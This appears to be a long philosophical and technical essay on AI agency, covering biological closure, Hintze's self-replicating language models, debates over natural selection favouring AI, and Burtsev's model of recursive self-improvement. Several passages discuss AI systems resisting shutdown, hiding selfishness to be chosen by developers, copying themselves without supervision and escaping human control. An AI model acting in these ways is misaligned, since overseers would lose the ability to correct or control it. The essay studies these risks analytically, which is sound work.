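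Closure is easy to achieve this way because the conditions require only one dependence in each direction. The pair qualifies even if engineers write most of the code, choose the data and start every run, just as the patient's organs qualified despite the pacemaker.

The code that one model writes produces the weights of the next, so the loop doesn't maintain any particular model. A biologist could object that closure therefore belongs at most to the lineage. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a cell doesn't preserve its individual enzymes either. It replaces worn molecules with new ones, and El-Hani and colleagues count replacement as a form of dependence.

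The lack of precariousness is a more serious problem. An enzyme that isn't replaced will be gone within days or weeks, but a file of weights would work just as well a year after training stops. Montévil and Mossio drew this contrast between organisms and computers, whose parts don't disintegrate when someone takes the computer apart. Frozen bacteria can also wait for years without doing anything, but only because the freezer holds off their decay, and once they thaw they must feed or die. A running model doesn't have to do anything comparable to persist. Its chips do wear out over the years, but writing training code does nothing to replace them.

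Montévil and Mossio held that a group of constraints doesn't realise closure by itself if it belongs to a larger closed system. The loop of weights and code runs inside a company, which depends on engineers, chip makers and power stations. If this larger network maintains itself, the closure belongs to the network, not the model.

Further links would also be easy to add. A model that adjusts the cooling of a data centre makes its chips last longer, so the chips depend partly on the weights. A model that orders replacement chips contributes a little more. After each addition, the system still meets the formal definition of closure, although the model is no closer to making a chip. How much of the maintenance comes from inside the system is more informative, and Montévil and Mossio allowed for this by treating the tendency towards closure as a matter of degree. At present, the model does the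 least to maintain the parts that decay fastest. If everyone who works on an AI system left, its power equipment and chips would fail one by one while its weights and code sat unchanged on their disks.

### Does closure admit too much?

The philosopher Justin Garson objected that such theories admit things that are plainly not alive. He imagined a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak helps preserve itself, but self-preservation is surely not its function. His other example was panic disorder. Each attack makes the sufferer more nervous, which makes further attacks more likely. The disorder sustains itself, yet we regard it as a malfunction.

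Both examples count against Garson's summary of the theory, that anything has a function if it contributes to its own persistence, but they are weaker objections to the full definition. The hole in the pipe is a constraint, because it directs the gas and stays the same while the gas escapes. The gas isn't a constraint, and it doesn't make or repair the hole but only keeps away someone who would close it. The hole therefore depends on no other constraint and fails the first condition. Panic disorder involves the nerves, glands and heart, which do maintain each other, but only as parts of a whole body. Closure therefore belongs to the body, and the attacks are a fault by the body's standards.

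Software is a harder case. Suppose programmers write compiler P in a language that only compiler Q can translate, and write Q in a language that only P can translate. Each compiler is unchanged while it translates, and each new version of one depends on the other. The pair therefore meets both conditions, although both compilers are tools. The further requirement of precariousness excludes the pair, because the files don't decay.

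We can replace the compilers with two robots that replace each other's worn parts with new ones from a store. Each depends on the other for repairs, and both would wear out in a few years if the repairs stopped, so they are closed and precarious. If they follow a fixed routine, we can exclude them by requiring adaptivity. But an engineer could easily program them to work more slowly when spare parts run low. A defender of the theory would then have to accept the robots as very simple agents or add another condition. Accepting them seems better to me than it would to many biologists, but either choice has a drawback, since the theory was supposed to explain why life is special.

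Some defenders avoid the choice by denying that closure is a definition. They treat it as a guide for building models of living things, and every model simplifies. They think it should be judged by whether it leads to good experiments, and that odd counterexamples matter little, just as physicists can usefully model surfaces as frictionless. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used the idea to model how breast cells in a gel form tissue. The cells rearrange the gel's fibres, and the fibres affect how the cells grow and move. Researchers can add or remove one constraint at a time to see what it contributes.

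This reply is consistent with what Montévil and Mossio wrote. They hoped that their account "might subsequently be used to develop models of biological organisation", and they left open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for life. But if closure is only a guide to modelling organisms, it can't establish that a machine is not an agent. Anyone who argues that AI systems lack agency because they lack closure has to treat closure as a definition, and then has to account for the robots.

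### Could a machine ever qualify?

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) defends the strict view that organisms set their own goals because they make themselves, while an algorithm's goals always come from someone else. A language model's goal, however general, is to complete text the way its developers trained it to. Jaeger considers "AI agent" a misnomer and recommends "algorithm" instead.

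His second argument is that a cell's hardware and software can't be separated. Engineers keep the two separate in computers so that one machine can run any program. But a cell reads its genes with enzymes, and it makes those enzymes by reading its genes. To work, the enzymes must fold into shape, which requires a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains. A comparable computer would run a program that built the processor it ran on. Jaeger thought real agency requires this integration, and he expected that general intelligence, if anyone created it, would come from a biological laboratory.

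The first argument is largely right about current models, since no language model makes itself or has to act to survive. But Jaeger also inferred that algorithms can't cope with ill-defined problems or reach general intelligence. This doesn't follow, because a system can be good at pursuing a goal that someone else gave it, as Anthropic's coding agents are. For the same reason, a lack of biological agency doesn't guarantee safety, because a system that competently pursues a badly chosen goal can do great harm without a stake in its own survival.

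Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also thought it unlikely that machines could become agents, and gave three further reasons. Organisms have a history, because each comes from an earlier organism. Their functions depend on the particular materials of their bodies, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough. And an AI system couldn't maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware. They concluded that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it, and that those people are responsible for the harm it does.

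The point about hardware is correct today, but it describes a limit of present technology that Cotra's self-sufficient population would have overcome. The argument from history is weaker still, because AI models increasingly help build other models. Soto and Sonnenschein are right that organisms depend on particular materials, but they did not show that something made of other materials couldn't maintain itself.

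Tomczyk was more open to the possibility of an artificial agent. In a 2025 article in *Diametros*, she argued that a person together with the device they are using, or a group of people, can be an autonomous agent although neither is an organism. A group creates the norms that govern its members. People in a queue, for example, wait their turn although nobody outside the queue imposed the rule. If a group can be autonomous without being alive, she reasoned, life is not strictly necessary for autonomy, and she did not rule out that people would one day create an artificial agent.

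However, she left wholly artificial systems outside the scope of the article, and her examples don't settle whether such systems could be autonomous because, as she acknowledged, living people supply the motivation in every group she discussed. Another objection, from the systems theorist John Mingers, is that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. Her argument does apply to an AI company, which is a group of people working with devices. On her criteria, the company could already be an autonomous agent even if none of its models is. Her examples don't show whether it would remain one if models gradually replaced the people.

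Part of the disagreement arises because "agency" covers several abilities. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, complained that the autonomy tradition tends to treat agency as a basic property of life without explaining how it could emerge from simpler matter. They distinguished four conditions:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates its own constraints.
- Goal-directedness: it maintains the conditions for its survival.
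- Agency: it anticipates what may happen and adjusts its dealings with the environment accordingly.
- Open-endedness: it changes what it can sense, what it can do and what it needs in order to survive.

The four abilities don't have to appear in a fixed order. In López-Díaz and Gershenson's account, biological agency builds on self-maintenance, so a coding agent lacks biological agency. But a coding agent that foresees a failing test and changes its plan shows some anticipation without any self-maintenance. We therefore learn more about such a system by asking about each ability separately than by asking whether it is an agent.

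The tradition's contrast between organisms and engineered systems may also be too sharp. Followers of Maturana and Varela often oppose autonomy to engineering, with its inputs, outputs and feedback. Raginsky (2023) replied in *Biological Autonomy* that modern control theory doesn't require labeling inputs and outputs in advance. It can describe control as a connection between systems that restricts what each can do, which is close to what biologists mean by a constraint.

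### Can a computer reproduce closure?

Rosen argued that no computer program could fully simulate an organism, which is a stronger claim than that present machines lack closure. In an organism, the components that carry out transformations also make each other, so a description of any one of them refers to the rest. He thought step-by-step computation could not capture this circular dependence.

Jaeger accepted that programs can imitate much of biological autonomy. Von Neumann's grid contained patterns that build copies of themselves, and in some formal languages a program's operations can rewrite its own rules. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues used such a language to build a computable model of Rosen's closure. Rubin and colleagues objected that the model allows computations that never finish. They argued that if every computation must stop, closure is subject to the halting problem. To confirm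 closure, a supervisor would have to check that all the system's loops complete, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Rubin and colleagues called their conclusions provisional.

The argument proves less than was suggested. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether every program stops, but it doesn't prevent us from answering that question for a particular program. It also doesn't make endless processes hard to simulate. Any computer can run a program that prints the number 1 forever, and a cell that keeps rebuilding itself might be similar. If biologists have already worked out the dependencies in a finite list of constraints, the pruning method finds the closed part in a finite number of steps.

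Rubin and colleagues separated three things that calling a system "non-computable" might mean. The first is that no algorithm can generate the system's behaviour. The second is that no finite set of axioms can capture everything about it. The third is that a computer model might predict the system correctly without explaining its autonomy or the meaning things have for it. Only the first would stop a computer from behaving like an organism, and the halting argument doesn't establish it.

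Even a perfect simulation of a cell would have closure only within the simulation. The simulated cell repairs its simulated membrane, but the computer running it still needs technicians and a power supply. A network of models, robots, chip factories and power stations that kept itself in repair would not be a simulation, because it would replace physical parts as they wore out. It could satisfy the definition of closure whether or not any program could predict everything it did, which limits what we can conclude about AI from the dispute.

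## Does reproducing itself make a system an agent?

Robots, chip factories and power stations that maintained one another could meet the biologists' definition of closure without ever reproducing. In nature, self-maintenance and reproduction usually occur together, so people can easily assume that anything able to reproduce must be some kind of agent. One researcher has built language models that reproduce and do almost nothing else, which offers a way to check this assumption.

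In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether a language model could be alive under a Darwinian definition of life. On this definition, a living system reproduces, its offspring inherit variations, and some variations lead to more offspring than others. The definition does not mention goals, so a system could be alive in this sense and still be a tool.

### Language models that have offspring

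The easiest way for a model to multiply is to copy the file that holds its weights. Pan and colleagues (2024) had already tested whether AI agents could do this and found that some could. The RepliBench benchmark (2025) had also tested for this ability. Hintze pointed out that such copies are exact, which leaves no variation for selection to act on.

Hintze therefore designed a small language model that has to train its own offspring. The model has about 1.2 million weights and has memorised a single text of about 1,800 characters. This text is a program for training a new model. The cycle runs as follows:

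1. A host program, which Hintze called the box, runs the text. This sets up a new network and trains it on the same text.
2. The box gives the new model a fixed opening phrase, and the model writes out the text from memory.
3. The box runs whatever the model wrote, and the cycle starts again.

The text serves as both instructions and training data, just as von Neumann's machine both follows and copies its tape. The model picks each character at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, and mutations occur when it picks a wrong one. The box supplies the computer and runs every step, but it never corrects the text. It also stops the models from reading each other's files, so an offspring can't copy its parent's weights.

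Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and had each parent write out its text 20 times. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the copies were exact. None of the inexact copies produced a working model, since almost any change to a program breaks it. To find out whether offspring inherit harmless mutations, Hintze added about 1,000 characters of comments, which the computer ignores. An error then changed one word in a comment, and all 20 of that model's offspring had the altered word, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

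Claude Opus 5.5, not the small model, wrote the text, under Hintze's direction. Hintze also tried nine leading models from various companies, and five wrote a text that produced working children and grandchildren. None of the 18 smaller models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. The models that could design a reproducing system therefore had no offspring themselves, while those that reproduced could only recite.

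### What selection did to them

Hintze next tested whether selection could improve a population of 100 such models. Hintze deliberately chose an ancestor that was bad at copying, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its text contained 48 lines that together determined the network's size and how it trained. An error in one of these lines changed the offspring slightly instead of breaking it.

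Every model received the same budget of 40 trillion calculations per generation. Training used up part of the budget, and each offspring cost one trillion of what was left:

number of offspring = 40 − training cost, rounded down.

Training the ancestor took 15.6 units, so it had 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 at random to form the next generation. Models that copied badly left mostly broken offspring, so accurate copying spread without anyone scoring the models on it. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the change, one that made the network slightly larger and one that made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

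An earlier population, by contrast, died out in generation 18. Hintze had chosen its parents by speed alone, so models that needed less computing to train were more likely to have offspring. A mutant then appeared that barely trained its offspring. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents, but its offspring could not reproduce. Selection acts only on the current generation, so it can favour a trait that leaves the next one unable to reproduce.

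In a further experiment, the models passed on their weights directly. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes. The program also contained rules for playing a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Models whose rules worked better had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The models started with a score of 50%, and the working ones reached only 57–60% on average before progress stalled.

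At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived because a two-character change in each turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which switched off mutation. Every child was then an exact copy of its parent. These lineages had an advantage because none of their children had a fatal mutation, but they could no longer improve at the game. Hintze tried to prevent exact copying in 80 further populations by stopping any child identical to its parent from reproducing, and all 80 died out.

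### Teaching a child

The models in these experiments contained little knowledge beyond their own text. To test whether a model could pass on general knowledge, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a freely available language model with 600 million weights. It was too small to write a reproducing program, so Hintze first trained it to output one verbatim. The program has the parent model generate a large amount of text, then trains a new network to match the parent's predictions on that text.

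After training on about 2 billion tokens, or fragments of words, the child could recite the program almost perfectly, but it had learned much less of everything else. On seven standard tests, its margin over chance was about a third of its parent's. For example, if guessing scores 25% on a test and the parent scores 55%, the child would score about 35%.

Training this child took about two days on a rented high-end chip or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze could not tell from the results whether more training would close the gap, and expected each further generation to lose more, as happens in model collapse. Training a population of 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one such graphics card. For now, a capable model can multiply by copying its file, which takes little compute but does not produce evolution, or by teaching a child, which takes far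 more compute and loses much of the parent's capability.

### Five cases and two definitions

Under the causal definition, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Under the biological definition, an agent is a system that keeps itself in existence and regulates its behaviour according to what it needs to survive. Reproduction is enough to make a system an agent only if everything that reproduces meets at least one of these definitions, and it is required for agency only if nothing that can't reproduce meets either.

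| Case | Does it reproduce? | Agent on the causal definition? | Agent on the biological definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-printing program | its text only, on a computer that runs it | no | no |
| Virus particle | yes, inside a host cell | no | no |
| Mule | no | yes | yes |
| Coding agent that never reproduces | no | yes | no |
| AI laboratory with its staff and models | it builds models, not laboratories | yes | disputed |

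Hintze's small model is more elaborate than the self-printing program, but the same verdicts apply to it. It outputs its text regardless of how many descendants this produces, if any, and it does nothing to preserve itself.

Hintze compared these models to viruses, which also depend on their surroundings for most of the process of reproduction. If researchers altered a type of cell so that entering it destroyed the virus, a virus particle would still enter, so it is not an agent on the causal definition. It also does not maintain itself, because it is inert outside a cell and the cell's machinery makes the new particles. Viruses still reproduce very successfully, so reproduction is not sufficient for agency on either definition.

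Agency does not require the ability to reproduce. A mule is almost always sterile, but it is as much an agent as a horse is. It eats, heals its wounds, looks for shade when it is hot, and learns to walk to the new place if its owner moves the water trough.

Reproduction still helps explain the mule's agency, because its cells divide and it inherited its abilities from a long line of ancestors. This fits Soto and Sonnenschein's view that organisms are agents partly because of their history. But the explanation doesn't apply to a coding agent. Engineers trained the underlying model on text and rewarded it for finishing tasks, and the resulting system changes its plan when a command stops working. It meets the causal definition without having offspring or descending from anything that reproduced itself. It fails the biological definition because its survival doesn't depend on what it does, and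 giving it offspring would not change that.

The laboratory is the hardest case. Kenton and colleagues used a firm as an example of an agent, because a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if its customers cared more about price. An AI laboratory is an agent for the same reason, since it would train different models if its customers wanted medical tools instead of programming tools. It is less clear whether it meets the biological definition. It hires replacements for staff who leave, buys new chips and goes bankrupt if it fails to bring in money. Tomczyk's view of groups would allow it to be an autonomous agent, while Mingers would object that it doesn't produce its own members. Neither argument depends on the laboratory building new models, so a law firm of the same size would get the same verdicts.

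### Could selection produce agents?

These cases concern single systems at one moment. Reproduction could still lead to agency over many generations, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) gives the best-known argument that it will. The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 account, in which natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, their offspring resemble them, and some variants leave more offspring than others. These conditions apply to individuals made of software as well as those made of cells.

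A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that one AI system in 1,000 has a trait that leads to 10% more copies per generation than the others leave. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it is then

(1 ÷ 999) × 1.1ⁿ

after n generations. Half of all systems have the trait after 73 generations, and 99.9% have it after 145. The trait might be anything that leads to more copies, such as being cheap to run, being pleasant to talk to or being difficult to switch off. No system has to want to spread.

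Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will make selection a dominant force in AI development, and that selection tends to favour selfishness, in a broad sense of the word. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor has a selfish trait, even if it was only doing what its users asked.

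In one of his examples, one company instructs its AI system never to break the law, and another instructs its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies then copy it. This resembles Branwen's proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, except that here the better performer also multiplies.

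Hendrycks also thought this could happen fast, because AI systems could copy and edit their own code, eventually hundreds or thousands of times an hour, while people lost influence over the results. The trait in the calculation would reach half the population in 73 generations, which would take about 45 minutes at 100 generations an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 years in humans. The faster rate could apply to the instructions and software around a model, which are quick to edit and test, but not to large models themselves, which take weeks or months to train.

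Hintze's twelve frozen lineages are a small-scale example of what the argument predicts. Their weights stopped changing, which resembles self-protection, although none of the models had any concept of itself or of the future. The population that died out shows that selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring in the next round, even when that doesn't help the lineage persist. Leaving the most offspring and persisting usually go together, but only because lineages in which they conflict don't last.

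The causal definition helps explain how a lineage can behave like an agent when its members do not. In another of Hintze's experiments, a single lineage evolved a perfect set of rules for the block-catching game in 107 steps. Each set of rules was fixed and would have gone on catching small blocks even if Hintze had started to penalise it. But if he had rewarded catching large blocks instead, the lineage would have evolved different rules. The rules and the process that selected them therefore count together as an agent, as do the thermostat and its designers. A population of viruses that evolves resistance to a drug also meets the definition. The direction in which a lineage evolves depends on who or what does the selecting, and in the game this was Hintze, who set the goal by deciding what to reward.

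### Domesticated or feral?

This is the basis of the main reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accepted that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but pointed out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek, obedient animals, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argued that Hendrycks defined natural selection to include breeding, then drew a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

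Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction, a criterion that *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* traces to the nineteenth century. By this test, AI systems are domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release after GPT-4. GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself that competed for survival. Developers also try to weed out models that deceive or disobey, which puts those traits at a disadvantage.

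Boudry and Friederich allowed that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, just as some breeders want fighting dogs. They also agreed with Hendrycks that if AI systems started to copy themselves without supervision, and the copies varied and competed for computing power, they would "go feral" like escaped farm animals. Selection could then produce systems that resist being switched off.

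They answered the point about competition with examples from other industries. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. They conceded that AI has many more uses than aircraft, and therefore many more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well. But they said that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though a crop occasionally turned out poisonous.

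In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised a weakness in the comparison with dogs. In *Evolvable AI*, they drew a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does, but they considered breeding risky too. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, which makes neither harder to control. But AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

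Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs now far outplay every human but are no harder to control. This example is not very reassuring, because skill at chess involves no knowledge of people or computers and so is no use for evading control. But a model that writes software and holds conversations has learned the skills that evasion would require. Boudry is right that ability alone doesn't supply a motive, but it makes a bad motive more dangerous if one arises some other way.

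A related dispute concerns deception. A model that understood how its developers chose between models might behave well only to be chosen. Boudry and Friederich objected that this assumes what it is meant to explain, since a model would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. But the selfishness need not have come from selection. Some theorists expect self-preservation to arise in any system with a long-term goal, because it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. Boudry finds that argument weak, and Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, noted that today's leading models have no single lasting goal of the kind it assumes. If self-preservation did arise this way even occasionally, though, developers who rejected every visibly selfish model would keep the ones that hid their selfishness well.

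In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues added that developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Hintze's frozen lineages support the broader point that a breeder doesn't control everything that evolves. These populations were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test, because Hintze decided which models had offspring. Hintze rewarded only playing the game well, but twelve of the populations still acquired a trait that Hintze had not selected for and that stopped them from improving at the game. When Hintze selected against the trait, the populations died. The trait was harmless, so this is not evidence that domesticated AI will seek power.

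Boudry accepted another warning from Müller and colleagues, that any imperfect attempt to eliminate feral systems would leave behind those best at escaping, as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. He expected a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and which has not been catastrophic.

Hendrycks's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone, and Boudry and Friederich describe the present situation better. Estep doubted that AI development meets even those conditions very well, because it lacks large populations of variants and a regular cycle of generations. But this is reassuring only while people choose which systems succeed the current ones. Boudry and Friederich also considered AI systems that plan their own evolution, and argued that this would not be blind selection either, since the systems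 would choose their successors with foresight. They are right, but such systems would no longer be domesticated. Their successors would have whatever traits the AI systems preferred, and we can't infer those traits from the history of dog breeding.

### What is it that reproduces?

Each verdict so far depends on an unstated assumption about where the system begins and ends. For AI, we could draw that boundary in several places, because a model is part of a larger software system, which is part of a company, which is part of an economy. Someone asking whether "the AI" reproduces or is an agent could mean any of these.

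The smallest candidate is the model itself, a file of weights. Engineers copy it, so it reproduces only in the sense that a document does. It does nothing until software runs it, so it is not an agent on either definition.

The model becomes an agent on the causal definition when it is given software that lets it run commands, store notes and use tools. It may also be able to copy its own file. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argued that assessments of the risk of evolution should examine this whole system, not only the model. The whole system matters because its instructions and stored notes can vary from copy to copy even when the weights are identical. So even if exact copies of the weights can't evolve, as Hintze remarked, the agent built around them may be able to.

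Estep observed that people at AI companies already do for AI systems what theorists feared the systems would do for themselves. Staff protect the weights from theft, obtain more chips and electricity, and work to make the next model more capable. A model with no interest in its own survival can therefore belong to a company that works hard to preserve and improve it, and someone who looked for self-preservation only in the model would miss this.

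The company, however, has no offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) pointed out that businesses vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. Rainey also described today's AI as "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating a lasting system. Releasing a new model therefore counts as reproduction if the unit is the model, since an earlier model helped to build it, but if the unit is the company, the release is more like replacing a part.

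Rainey thought that AI could change this. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the businesses that produced the most successful descendants. These businesses would probably keep the employees who followed the AI system's decisions and let the others go. Selection would then act on people and AI together, although neither had set out to bring this about.

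The economy as a whole is the largest candidate. It makes the chips, generates the power and trains the engineers, so it maintains far more of what it needs than any company does. But there is only one world economy, so selection cannot act on it, and no one makes decisions on its behalf. Under the causal test, the firms and governments within it would be more natural candidates for agents. Larger units generally do more of their own upkeep but have less that resembles offspring, so no single choice of unit makes AI both reproduce and maintain itself as a bacterium does.

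A part can also remain a tool while the whole changes. Rainey draws a comparison with mitochondria, which supply energy in complex cells. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that joined with another microbe and lost most of their genes as the two became a single organism. Rainey warned that AI might be a similar case that people fail to recognise, because it first appears as a product they made and use. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that began the process ends up in control, so humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria. The AI models in such a partnership might never meet either definition of agency by themselves.

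The choice of unit also affects what a safety rule would require. Müller and colleagues recommended that the reproduction of AI systems remain under complete and centralised human control. If the unit is the model with its software, a developer can comply by ensuring that no system copies itself without permission. If the unit is a company's line of models, people would also have to keep control of how each successor is trained and released, because models could write the training code, run the training and approve the release without any of them copying itself.

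## When does AI help with AI research begin to amplify itself?

If AI systems write the training code and run the training, a company's models might improve faster with each generation even though none of them copies itself. But faster research doesn't always amplify itself. If a new coding model saves every engineer an hour a day, research speeds up once and may then continue at the new pace. The speedup amplifies itself only if the extra research produces a better model, and that model speeds up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the remaining discoveries.

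In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derived a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that distinguishes the two cases. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer than one. In Burtsev's model, gains in research ability reproduce instead of infections.

### The recursive reproduction number

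The model describes a whole research operation, including its staff, computers and testing procedures. Its central variable, x, is the AI's research capability, which Burtsev measured by the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so x rises by about 0.69 if the cost of every task halves. Three quantities determine what a small rise in x does to later research:

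- Recursive gain, a, is how strongly the rise would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way. If a = 4, raising x by 0.01 would increase productivity by about 4%.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this potential gain that survives the development process and reaches the successor. If a model suggests ten equally good improvements and the company manages to test and adopt six, χ is 0.6.
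- Hardening, σ, is how quickly research gets more difficult. If σ = 2, raising x by 0.01 uses up enough easy discoveries to reduce productivity by about 2%.

The speed of progress is then

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ,

where r is the baseline productivity that staff and computing provide, f(x) falls as research gets harder, and Φ is the accumulated boost from AI. By definition, Φ rises by χa for each unit of x, and the logarithm of f falls by σ. Leaving delays aside for now, a small rise Δx therefore changes the logarithm of the speed by

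(χa − σ) × Δx.

Now imagine two identical laboratories, one of them slightly ahead. If χa is greater than σ, the leader also moves faster, so its lead grows. If χa is smaller, the leader moves more slowly and the other catches up. The boundary is where χa = σ, which is why the threshold is 1 for the recursive reproduction number,

R = χa/σ.

With a = 4, χ = 0.4 and σ = 2, raising x by 0.01 adds 1.6% to productivity and takes away 2%, so R is 0.8 and gains fade. If the company improves its testing so that χ rises to 0.6, the same increase in x adds 2.4%, so R is 1.2 and gains amplify, even though the AI model is no more capable.

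### Why more staff or computing may not help

If a company doubles r, it progresses twice as fast, but R stays the same because r appears in neither χa nor σ. The company gains from AI twice as fast and also uses up easy discoveries twice as fast. A company with an R of 0.8 could therefore triple its speed by spending more and still have an R of 0.8.

Burtsev claimed this only for the simplest version of the model. In practice, extra resources can raise χ as well as r. If a shortage of chips is delaying tests of good ideas, more chips will raise χ. More staff will too, if they spend their time checking the AI model's suggestions. Whether an investment brings a company closer to the threshold depends on which bottleneck it relieves.

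The length of a development cycle has a different effect. An improvement helps later research only after the company has built it into a successor, which takes some time τ. If λ is the rate at which a small lead grows and v is the current speed of progress, Burtsev's equations give

λ/(vσ) + 1 = R × e^(−λτ).

As v becomes very large, the first term approaches zero and λ approaches (ln R)/τ, so a lead can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however many people and chips the company adds. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.2², or 1.44, in a year. Cutting the cycle to three months raises the limit to 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. If R is only 1.02, the limit with six-month cycles is about 4% a year, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary progress.

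### Amplification can end

Research may also get harder faster as it nears the limit of what current methods can achieve. Burtsev modelled this by putting today's capability at x = 0 and the limit at x = 1. In the reference case f(x) = (1 − x)², which gives

σ = 2/(1 − x).

Continuing the example with a = 4:

| Capability x | χ | χa | σ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
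| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.6 |

With χ at 0.6, R falls to 1 when x reaches one sixth. Amplification ends there, but progress continues and the laboratory keeps its gains. A scientific breakthrough could restart amplification by raising the limit. If the limit rises from 1 to 2 when x is 0.5, σ drops from 4 to 2/(2 − 0.5), or about 1.3, and R rises from 0.6 to 1.8. Self-improvement might therefore come in several bursts.

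Feedback can speed up progress a lot even if R never reaches 1. Burtsev ran simulations with AGI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, calibrated so that without feedback AGI would take 24 years and superintelligence 96. With a = 0.5, R stayed below 1 throughout, yet superintelligence arrived about 22 years sooner. With a = 15, both arrived within five years, less than six months apart.

The simulations are not forecasts, because Burtsev had no direct measurements of a or σ and chose values that would show different patterns. They also assume that χ starts at 0.5 and rises smoothly towards 1 as AI becomes more capable, but χ could fall instead. For example, if engineers can check 100 suggestions a week and a better model makes 300, two thirds of the suggestions go unchecked, though engineers who can spot the best ones will lose less than two thirds of the value.

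### Two laboratories can amplify together

Laboratories learn from each other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, so neither amplifies its own gains. Suppose also that each unit of gain at one of them produces 0.5 units at the other. If laboratory A makes a gain of 1 unit, it spreads as follows:

| Cycle | Gain at A | Gain at B | Total |
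|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.73 |

The total grows by a factor of 1.2 in each cycle, because every unit produces 0.7 units at the laboratory where it arose and 0.5 at the other. For unequal laboratories, Burtsev put the numbers into a matrix and took its spectral radius, which is the factor by which the total eventually grows per cycle. Here the spectral radius is also 1.2.

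An inspector who examined either laboratory alone would find 0.7 and conclude that its gains fade. The exchange between them raises the joint number above the threshold. If each transferred only 0.2 to the other, the joint number would be 0.9, which is below it. Secrecy between competitors can therefore keep an industry below the threshold, though it also hides from outsiders how close each company is.

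### An estimate from economics

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reached a very similar condition and tried to put real numbers into it. They tracked algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company learns to train an equally good model with half the computing. They call acceleration self-sustaining if efficiency would grow at an increasing rate even with staff and computing held fixed.

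They expressed the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1.

If Burtsev's x is the logarithm of efficiency and we ignore the delay, this product equals χa/σ. The return to research reflects hardening, because it is low when extra effort yields few new discoveries.

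Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The remaining elasticity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

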